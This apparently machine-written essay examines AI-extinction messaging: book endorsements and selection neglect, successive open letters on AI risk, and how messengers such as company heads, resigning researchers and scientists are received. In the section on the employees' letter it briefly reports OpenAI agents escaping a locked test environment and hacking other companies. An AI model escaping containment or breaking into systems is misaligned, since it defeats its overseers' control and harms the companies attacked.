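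Reviews are a useful check on endorsements, because authors do not decide which reviews appear. The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* noticed the "glowing testimonials" but thought the book's flaws kept it from being an effective warning. The reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found the prose persuasive but the central thesis unproven. That thesis depends on how hard it is to give AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A reader who saw only the praise from former security officials would not learn that others who write about security had these doubts.

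### Evidence about the book and evidence about the Overton window

One defender of the endorsements accepted that they are extremely weak evidence that the book is correct, but thought the announcement was mainly a celebration of a possible shift in the Overton window. Many people in AI safety had tried over the years to get similar endorsements for their own projects and failed.

The filter matters less for a claim about the Overton window. Wolfsthal's endorsement is evidence that the book is right only if the reader trusts his judgement of the argument. But even if he is completely mistaken about AI, his endorsement shows that a former White House adviser can publicly praise a book with this title, which indicates what people in his position are now willing to say.

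The reaction of one of Soares's friends gives this reading some further support. The friend had helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, and had disagreed with Soares's advice to make it blunter. As endorsements for the book arrived, the friend said these were "slightly breaking" their picture of what people could say in Washington.

But showing a shift requires a comparison with the past, and nobody had offered an equally good book to the same people a few years earlier. The LessWrong user whose friendship led to Bernanke's endorsement guessed that the book would have won roughly the same endorsements in 2021, and maybe in 2016, because it persuades general readers. The failures of other AI safety projects are only a rough comparison, because not all of them had a large publisher or a finished book to show.

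The list of names also suggests who was free to speak. Wolfsthal, Eddy, Spaulding, Shanahan and Bernanke had all left their government posts, while most serving officials kept their praise private. At most, then, it had become acceptable for former officials, who had no post to lose, to praise the book publicly.

### Whether readers allow for the filter

Laboratory experiments suggest that many people forget about evidence they cannot see. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants to estimate the average of six random numbers. After they made an initial guess, a computer showed them mainly the numbers that fitted that guess. Participants knew this rule and could have corrected for it, but a substantial fraction just averaged the numbers on the screen. A reminder about the hidden numbers cut the error by about half.

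*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) tested what people need to know about the filter. The researchers gave students in Valencia a virtual urn and asked whether 10%, 40% or 60% of its balls were red. The computer repeatedly drew five balls and showed the students every red one but only about one in ten of the blue ones. All three answers were equally likely to be correct, so students who reasoned well should have chosen 60% about a third of the time.

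Students who knew the exact rule chose 60% in 31% of their guesses. Those who knew only that some draws were missing chose it in 53%, hardly better than the 57% among students who had no warning. The vague warning did not make them less confident either.

Someone reading a book jacket is in much the same position as the students with the vague warning. Most adults know that publishers print praise and leave out criticism, but they do not know how many people declined to endorse the book. The comparison is imperfect because the students were new to the urn, whereas readers have seen endorsements all their lives and may have learned to discount them.

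The person on LessWrong who defended the endorsements as evidence about the Overton window also wanted a more prominent disclaimer about filtering. The experiment in Valencia suggests that a general disclaimer would do little. A count would be more useful, such as a note that the team asked seven national security professionals and five gave strong praise.

### Why a stark title can make an endorsement count for more

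Several people on LessWrong argued that the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the book's endorsements strengthen each other. Such a title makes people wonder whether the authors are cranks, and a respected name is one of the quickest ways to settle that. The endorsement is also more surprising than it would be on a book with a vague, inoffensive title. The dispute over the title was partly about whether it would make people trust the authors less, and on this argument endorsements can win back some of that trust.

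Suppose, for example, that a reader thinks one in ten books about the end of the world is credible, meaning that it deserves a serious hearing, and that cranks wrote the other nine. By that estimate, 100 out of 1,000 such books are credible and 900 are not.

If a book has a stark title, the chance that any one person the author asks will endorse it is 60% for a credible book and 10% for a crank book, because few people will risk their reputation on a crank book. With a mild title, the chances are 70% and 50%, because praising a book that sounds harmless carries little risk.

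| Invented case | Credible books with an endorsement, out of 100 | Crank books with an endorsement, out of 900 | Chance that an endorsed book is credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark title, author asks one person | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Mild title, author asks one person | 70 | 450 | about 13% |
| Stark title, author asks 20 people, and the reader learns only that at least one agreed | almost 100 | about 790 | about 11% |

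Under the stark title, one endorsement raises the reader's belief that the book is credible from 10% to 40%. Under the mild title, an endorsement hardly changes that belief, although a credible book is more likely to get one. If the reader learned that the only person asked had refused, belief would fall slightly further under the stark title, to about 5%, compared with about 6% under the mild one.

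The last row of the table shows the effect of filtering. A crank who asks 20 people can expect about two to agree, so most cranks will have a name to print, and a reader who learns only that somebody agreed has learned almost nothing. The reader would learn far more from knowing how many of the 20 agreed. If 12 had, the book would almost certainly be credible, and if only one had, it would almost certainly not be.

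These calculations assume that the people asked decide independently, so that once we know whether a book is credible, knowing one person's answer doesn't help us predict another's. Under that assumption, and with the same invented chances, five acceptances out of seven would raise belief above 99%. Real endorsers are less independent, because they may know each other, come through the same contacts, or agree more readily once they hear who else has agreed. If the later endorsers had only followed the first, their names would add no evidence and belief would stay at 40%.

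Philosophers disagree about how to count opinions that are not independent. Alvin Goldman has criticised the idea that a novice should "go by the numbers" when experts disagree. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is true in general.

The example also assumes that the reader starts with the same 10% belief under both titles, but a stark title may well make people more suspicious. If it cut the starting belief to 5%, one endorsement would still raise it to 24%, compared with 13% under the mild title. The stark title would lose its advantage only if it cut the starting belief below about 2.5%. This comparison covers only endorsed books. If an author can't find a respected person willing to praise a starkly titled book, the title may still make readers suspicious, with no endorsement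 to offset that.

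## Open letters: short texts and long lists of names

Everyone who signs an open letter puts their name to the same words, so someone who objects to part of the text has to stay off the list or sign something they only partly believe. Each claim or demand that organisers add therefore tends to reduce the number of people who will sign, and they have to balance a stronger text against a broader list. People who endorse a book, by contrast, write their own sentences, so General Shanahan could ask for the proposals in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be heard while still doubting its main claim.

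An open letter can lose potential signatories quickly as demands are added. If 1,000 experts would sign a bare expression of concern, and each added demand put off 5% of those still willing, about 770 would remain after five demands and about 215 after thirty. Real losses are probably smaller, because someone who dislikes one demand often dislikes several, and people do sign texts they partly disagree with. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS told Roose that he kept his 2023 statement short because he did not want a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which "dilutes the message".

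| Text | Length | Main request | Some well-known signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | about 590 words | Stop training the most powerful AI for at least six months | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio |
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 30 words | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists and the public agree to it | Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Geoffrey Hinton |
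| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 157 words | Develop the means to slow AI down if necessary | Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta |

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is the longest of the four texts and contains the most demands. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also lists seven further measures, including new regulators, watermarks for AI-generated material, legal liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

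The letter's reasons were as varied as its demands. It asked, in four rhetorical questions, whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, let them take even the fulfilling jobs, let them replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilisation. A researcher could share the last fear and still think that a six-month pause would achieve nothing or that watermarks were irrelevant. FLI's staff had written the text in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign groups. Everybody else first saw it when FLI asked them to sign, so they could not negotiate the wording.

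Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, and FLI's count eventually reached 31,810. But as Roose noted, few signatories worked at the leading AI labs, whose cooperation the pause required. None of the major companies paused. According to Castanet's 2025 news report *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, Musk was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

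The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also had trouble with its list of signatories. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that someone shared the letter on social media too early and that people maliciously added false names. Some genuine signatories publicly hedged their support, and FLI answered that they did not have to agree with the letter "a hundred percent".

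### The CAIS statement

Two months later, CAIS published a statement that explicitly mentioned extinction and proposed no measures. Its signatories declared that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples of those risks. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.

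Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who worried about powerful AI but might disagree about particular risks or remedies. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. He also wanted to correct the impression, which he said was common even among AI researchers, that only a "handful of doomers" were concerned.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement, which Time called their "most unified statement yet" on existential risk. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an overview for general readers, contrasts it with the pause letter, which put less emphasis on existential risk but called for restrictions. This suggests that company heads objected more to the demand for a pause than to the word "extinction".

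The comparison is imperfect because the organisers also recruited signatories differently. CAIS first approached a few famous researchers, including Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely, and the statement reached the labs from there. Company heads may also have signed because a statement without demands did not commit their companies to anything. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

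The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) avoided FLI's trouble with false names by confirming each signature through email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories also included philosophers, legal scholars, climate scientists and pandemic researchers, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

### How the public took the same sentence

Because the CAIS statement is a single sentence, pollsters can ask people directly whether they agree with it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their comments by theme. The last column of the table converts the results into shares of the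 whole sample.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% | 2% |

Only about 7% of the sample gave disbelief in extinction as a reason. More people may hold that view, since respondents chose what to mention, but many of the comments were about the comparison. One respondent wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Others thought climate change was more urgent, and younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to mention competing priorities (43.3% against 27.8%). CAIS had used pandemics and nuclear war to show how serious the risk was, but some people read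 this as a ranking and rejected it. Rethink Priorities noted that "alongside" could mean that AI matters as much as nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list. They also cautioned that people who reject the comparison may be just as worried about AI as they would have been without it.

Other early polls with the same wording gave quite different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. These polls are now two to three years old, and the groups are too different to show a trend.

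Kestin and Soares provide newer data from March 2026, when Soares spoke at Harvard about his book. Of the 89 people who answered both of their surveys, 93% agreed with the CAIS sentence before the event and 96% agreed afterwards. But these people had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and the speaker was one of the researchers, so their answers do not show whether agreement among Americans in general has risen since 2023.

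The sentence is also easy to agree with. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still want governments to work on preventing it, and someone who calls AI "a global priority" in a survey may never think about it when voting.

### Thirty words and a much wider list

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's short *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it. Extinction appears only in the preamble, at the end of a list of concerns that starts with people becoming economically obsolete. Whereas the CAIS statement had asked people to endorse the extinction claim without a remedy, this one asked them to endorse a remedy for whatever reason they chose.

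The people who signed were also different. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak signed, but so did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did evangelical leaders, the musician will.i.am, and the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Stephen Fry.

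Castanet reported that the organisers included Bannon and Beck to appeal to President Trump's movement, while his staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that earlier disputes had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had now become mainstream. He had written to the heads of all the major US developers but did not expect them to sign, because they were in a race that none of them felt able to leave. He wanted to "stigmatize" the race until the US government stepped in. This plan did not depend on signatures from company heads, which had been the main attraction of the CAIS list.

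Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* described the first signatories as more than 800 public figures. FLI then opened the statement to everyone. It has published two totals, 71,390 on the statement's site and 134,015 on its page of open letters, and both are more than double the total for the pause letter. A prohibition with no fixed end is a harsher demand than a six-month pause, so harsher demands do not always attract fewer signatures. But this one seems to have deterred a particular kind of signatory.

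The reception was mixed. In *Steves Unite*, Harrison Dupré called the list "staggeringly idiosyncratic". The conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA reported the statement on its website, which suggests that the news reached some of FLI's intended audience. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that FLI also published a poll in which 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

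The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and its allies took the idea of a broad coalition further in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a text about keeping humans in charge of AI. Its site displays the logos of about 40 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, ControlAI and PauseAI. Unlike most famous individuals, a union or church body can pass a text on to its members. FLI summarises the declaration as a choice between replacing people and using trustworthy AI to protect their dignity and liberty and strengthen communities, without mentioning extinction.

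### The employees' letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

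Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. By 2 August the list had grown to 1,324 names (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic issued statements of support. Five people near the top of the list, including Amodei and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, had also signed the 2023 CAIS statement, which used the word "extinction", as the new text did not.

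The blogger Zvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this omission was necessary, because the organisers would have lost signatories if they had said more. They asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, so people who thought it too early to slow down could still sign. They also chose "pace" over "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown", which had featured in earlier disputes. Zvi believes that many people would not have signed if the letter had used the word "stop".

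Soares went through the letter clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". Its opening sentence says only that a better future is "not guaranteed", and he remarked that no engineer would talk that way about a bridge that might collapse. He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks", because he suspected newcomers would take it to mean today's security breaches, while many signatories meant the destruction of humanity. He would have preferred the letter to say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Zvi agreed that people ought to be able to say this, but defended the ambiguity because it let people with either concern sign. Soares was still glad the statement existed and thanked its coordinators.

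Some news coverage did not preserve the letter's careful wording. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, which they had not done. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained the difference and described the language as careful and "slightly vague". Organisers who choose a mild verb to win signatories may therefore find that the public hears a stronger one. However, the organisers' verb suited at least one company head, Sam Altman, who said in a podcast interview released that same day that "we may have to pace" AI development.

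### Hidden disagreement

Critics of short statements say a long list of names under a vague text looks like more agreement than there is. Schneier, for example, signed the CAIS statement without believing that AI posed a risk of extinction.

The employees' letter covers an even wider range of views, and The Decoder observed that its signatories do not agree with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause, while a third OpenAI employee, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently want "an indefinite ban". FLI's 2025 statement was also open to interpretation, even though it used the word "prohibition". Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

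The organisers reply that nobody claimed wider agreement. Hendrycks deliberately sought people who disagreed about risks and remedies, and their shared concern was still news to anyone who thought only a few eccentrics were worried. A longer text might not have revealed their differences, since some signatories of the 590-word pause letter disagreed with parts of it. This reply is sound as long as campaigners cite a letter only for what its text contains. It would be misleading to tell a senator that 1,300 AI employees want a slowdown, or that Schneier expects extinction. The organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" reduced the problem by publishing signatories' personal comments beside the list, though only 70 of the first 1,134 left one.

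### The price of a signature

Signing takes a minute and commits nobody to anything. Musk signed a call for a pause while starting a company to compete with the labs he wanted to pause. But signing is riskier for some people than for others. A copy of the employees' list saved on launch day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Some of those who withheld their names, nearly a quarter of the total, probably feared trouble at work or online. McCoy, who signed by name, expected objections from followers who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

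The risk of signing also depends on the employer. Zvi reproduces an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's chief executive had signed and the company supported the letter, so its staff risked little. It may also employ more people who worry about AI. These percentages are more informative than the praise on a book jacket, because they give readers some idea of how many people could have signed. But we don't know how many employees heard about the letter in time, and Zvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff, so the figures don't show that the other 90% of Anthropic's employees opposed it.

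Two of Zvi's readers disagreed about what such a list can achieve. One argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on their own managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. This reader expected a letter aimed at US policy to fail, and recalled that physicists had little influence on nuclear policy even though they had built the bomb. The other reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, called such letters "DAMN USEFUL" because officials know they cannot judge the subject themselves, and a credible public signal gives them cover to act. On this view, even a signature that takes little effort can be useful if an official can point to the name.

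### Do famous names cheapen the list?

The signatories of the 2025 open letter on superintelligence included Prince Harry as well as the AI scientists Bengio and Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among them. But headlines have room for only two or three names, and Castanet and Engadget both chose Prince Harry. His signature is not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, and a sceptical reader may wrongly suspect that the organisers turned to celebrities because they had run out of scientists.

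FLI's best defence is the text that the celebrities signed. One of its two conditions for lifting the prohibition is strong public support, and a duke or a broadcaster is as entitled as a computer scientist to say whether the public has been consulted. The preamble also presents the list as a record of who opposes a rush to superintelligence, not as a panel of experts. A mixture of names is useful for that purpose, because Republicans would find it hard to dismiss a demand from Steve Bannon as a Democratic cause, and Democrats would find it hard to dismiss one from Susan Rice as a Republican cause. But a Democrat who dislikes Bannon may trust the statement less because he signed it, and the total number of signatures does not show how many people reacted that way.

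## Company insiders, celebrities and online creators as messengers

People judge a warning partly by who gives it. They consider whether the messenger knows the subject, is honest and is somebody like them, and what the messenger would gain from convincing them. Steve Bannon's signature on a thirty-word open letter may therefore reassure one reader and put off another.

*Testing how different narrative perspectives achieve communication objectives and goals*, a study of science videos, draws on research showing that audiences typically judge a communicator's warmth, which includes honesty and friendliness, before competence. Audiences rate scientists well on competence but less well on warmth, because scientists are commonly stereotyped as aloof and more interested in knowledge than in morality. The study recommends that scientists present themselves as well-meaning individuals who share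 beliefs and experiences with their audience.

People also have more reason to believe a messenger who speaks against his own interest. A mechanic who says a car is fine is more credible than one who says it needs a new engine, because he gives up paid work by saying so. For a similar reason, a Republican politician who affirms climate science is harder to dismiss as partisan than a Democrat who does the same. But when the head of an AI company says that AI could kill everyone, many people suspect him of promoting his product, even though the warning seems to go against his interest.

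### Company heads

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a test of warnings from AI company heads on liberal and conservative focus groups, whose members turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened. In July 2026 the groups heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies building AI, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the three names with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI company Hugging Face, and the message became much more persuasive. Engagious gives no scores or sample sizes, and it also changed other parts of the script, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from dropping the company heads.

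Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who campaigns for AI safeguards, offers a possible explanation in an interview with Shapira in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* He says Americans distrust the big technology companies, which tell them AI will take their jobs, and then hear that it could also wipe out humanity. His point was that the industry's money would not win the public over, but the same distrust could weaken the industry's warnings. Steinhauser and his wife Randan are recruiting parents and faith leaders to the cause. A conservative congregation may see a pastor as one of their own, even though he knows less about AI than Altman does.

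Company heads also struggle to make the message sound honest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that people who hear that today's AI will transform their lives look at their own experience and wonder what the fuss is about. If they hear instead that tomorrow's AI will be vastly more powerful, they ask why the company is racing to build it. According to Axios, company insiders mean what they say and work with models the public has not seen. The public therefore cannot check the experience behind the warning.

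### Is the warning a sales pitch?

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, accepts in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the risks may be real and that the people describing them may be sincere. He argues that their warnings can still work as advertising, "intentional or not". OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. To justify those valuations, he argues, they need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human race. He also points out that investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI after the pause letter of 2023 caused similar alarm.

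Many journalists share this suspicion. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, a reporter says that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. She thinks the press is still recovering from cryptocurrency, which was promoted as world-changing and led to a lot of fraud.

Serazio explains how a warning that AI might kill people could help sales, but he offers no evidence that such a warning has led anyone to buy AI or shares in an AI company. His own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that the industry prefers another pitch when it pays for advertising. But investors might respond to a different pitch than households do.

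Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, replies that companies using extinction as marketing would want their employees to talk about it. He says they instead discourage it, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic, and that worried employees keep resigning so that they can speak. Some earlier evidence supports this. Semafor's *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns* (2024) reports on a letter in which 13 current and former employees of AI companies complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, including about extinction. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* adds that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Altman answered that OpenAI had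 never taken back anyone's shares and would change the paperwork.

Zvi's reply works better for employees than for their bosses. A company that wanted to use fear as advertising might well let only its chief executive speak. A better test of company heads is whether they support rules that go against their companies' interests. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises Anthropic for quietly circulating a draft federal bill under which the government could halt a model's training only through a single court in Washington. Each order would expire after 45 days, and Wiblin is unsure whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would be enough to obtain an order. Anthropic may sincerely fear both extinction and clumsy regulators, but anyone who already suspects a sales pitch will find the bill hard to reconcile with the warnings.

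The objection also applies to some messengers much more than to others.

| Messenger | What a warning might earn them | What it might cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | Investment, customers and influence over new rules | Stricter regulation |
| Current employee | More valuable shares | Trouble at work |
| Former employee | Attention, and more valuable shares if they kept any | Future jobs in the industry |
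| University scientist | Attention and research grants | The respect of colleagues who disagree |
| Campaign group | Donations and book sales | Credibility, if the warning looks foolish |
| Online creator | Views and sponsorship | The audience's trust |

Nobody in the table is completely disinterested, but only people with a stake in an AI company benefit from making its product sound powerful. These people are not entirely separate from the AI safety movement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Political groups backed by Anthropic's rivals accuse the movement of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, denies that campaigners raise the alarm to help the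 companies, though he thinks many of them are too close to the industry.

### People who leave

Someone who resigns before giving a warning has at least given up a salary. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, aged 75, after ten years there, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on his employer. He objected to the suggestion that he had left to criticise Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. He had less of a career left to lose than a younger researcher, and his authority came mainly from his scientific work, which helped make modern AI possible. Journalists call him the "Godfather of AI", as Semafor did when it reported that he had endorsed the employees' letter. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, science's most prestigious awards have helped worried researchers reach more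 people.

Jacob Coxon was almost unknown when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, aged 27. He wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that his post had more than 115 million views. She also reported that he gave up his shares by leaving after four months, because Anthropic employees must stay for six months before they own them. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

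Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, where he used to work, so he would gain if fear made AI companies more valuable. But he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and suggested a temporary ban on making AI models more capable, neither of which seems likely to raise the price of those shares.

Much of the press treated the lost shares as proof that he meant it. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasted him with people who speak only once their money is safe. Other reports blurred this point. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gave him three years at Anthropic, which was his total for both companies. Three years at Anthropic alone would have taken him well past the six-month mark. Giving up shares shows that a person is sincere, but it is little evidence that he is right.

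Coxon also made statements that weakened his own case. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, and that he was worried about the future. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. Such admissions should help a messenger seem honest, though few of them made it into headlines.

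Coxon's most useful support came from Evan Hubinger, who had kept his job leading Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend). Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, and NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He presumably has a financial interest in Anthropic, but he added that the company had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, which is hard to read as marketing. The percentage may have been less helpful, since Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) warns that researchers' talk of probabilities sounds "utterly foreign" to most people.

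Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI can escape human control, then published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers they should certainly distrust her, because the company pays her. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* calls this the most honest answer to the marketing question. Her answer cannot settle that question, but she disclosed a conflict of interest that viewers might otherwise have discovered for themselves.

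The interviews are also filtered evidence. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found people through its own contacts, that safety staff are over-represented, and that ten more interviews remain unpublished. Palisade admits that the sample is not representative. In a broader survey from December 2024 by the research group AI Impacts, 1,489 respondents gave a median chance of 10% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Neel Nanda, who told Palisade at least 10%, is therefore near the median, while Geoffrey Irving, who compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, is far above it. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, so its figures may be skewed as well.

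Resignations may also lose their force as they become more common. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, began the announcement of his own by admitting that they had become "something of a cliché". Zvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson is not especially worried about existential risk. Earlier in 2026, Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* covered two other departures together. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter saying that "the world is in peril", while Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because she objected to advertising in ChatGPT. A reader who remembers only that researchers keep quitting over safety could easily think that all three were warning about extinction.

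### Scientists

Scientists outside the companies can warn about AI without having anything to sell, but the public gives them little credit for this. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys of US adults to compare AI scientists with others. Respondents rated each group from 1 to 5, with higher scores being more favourable.

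| Perception | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

The public sees AI scientists as nearly as competent as other scientists but considerably less trustworthy. They score worst on unintended consequences, meaning that many people think their work is causing unplanned harm. These people may already accept part of the warning about AI but distrust the scientists who give it. The survey treated AI scientists as one group, so we do not know whether people trust those who warn about AI more than those who build it.

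Political differences were small. Across all the questions, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists two years earlier. A scientist may therefore be a safer choice than a chief executive for a politically mixed audience. However, this survey and the Engagious focus groups took place more than a year apart, and news about AI may have changed attitudes in between.

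In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested how much the messenger matters once people are listening. They ran a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI helps the environment, and others read that it does damage. Within each group, the text came from either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from -100 to 100.

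The content changed people's views substantially. The favourable text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from the news. The unfavourable text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points respectively. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, but the messenger clearly affected only how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it. They cite an earlier study of home heating that compared four messengers and also found that the content mattered and the messenger did not.

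This is a good reason not to expect a large effect from changing the messenger, but the experiment's messengers were quite similar. The journalists were reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on science, and neither messenger had an obvious stake in the answer. Altman and a pastor differ far more than these two did. Claims about energy use are also easier to believe than claims about extinction. Like other message tests, this one could not measure whether a messenger gets people to look at the message at all.

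### Creators and the people who fund them

Online creators are good at attracting viewers. ControlAI told The Philadelphia Inquirer that all the videos on its own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid a creator to make got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. An episode that it sponsored of the popular science programme *SciShow* got 1.8 million.

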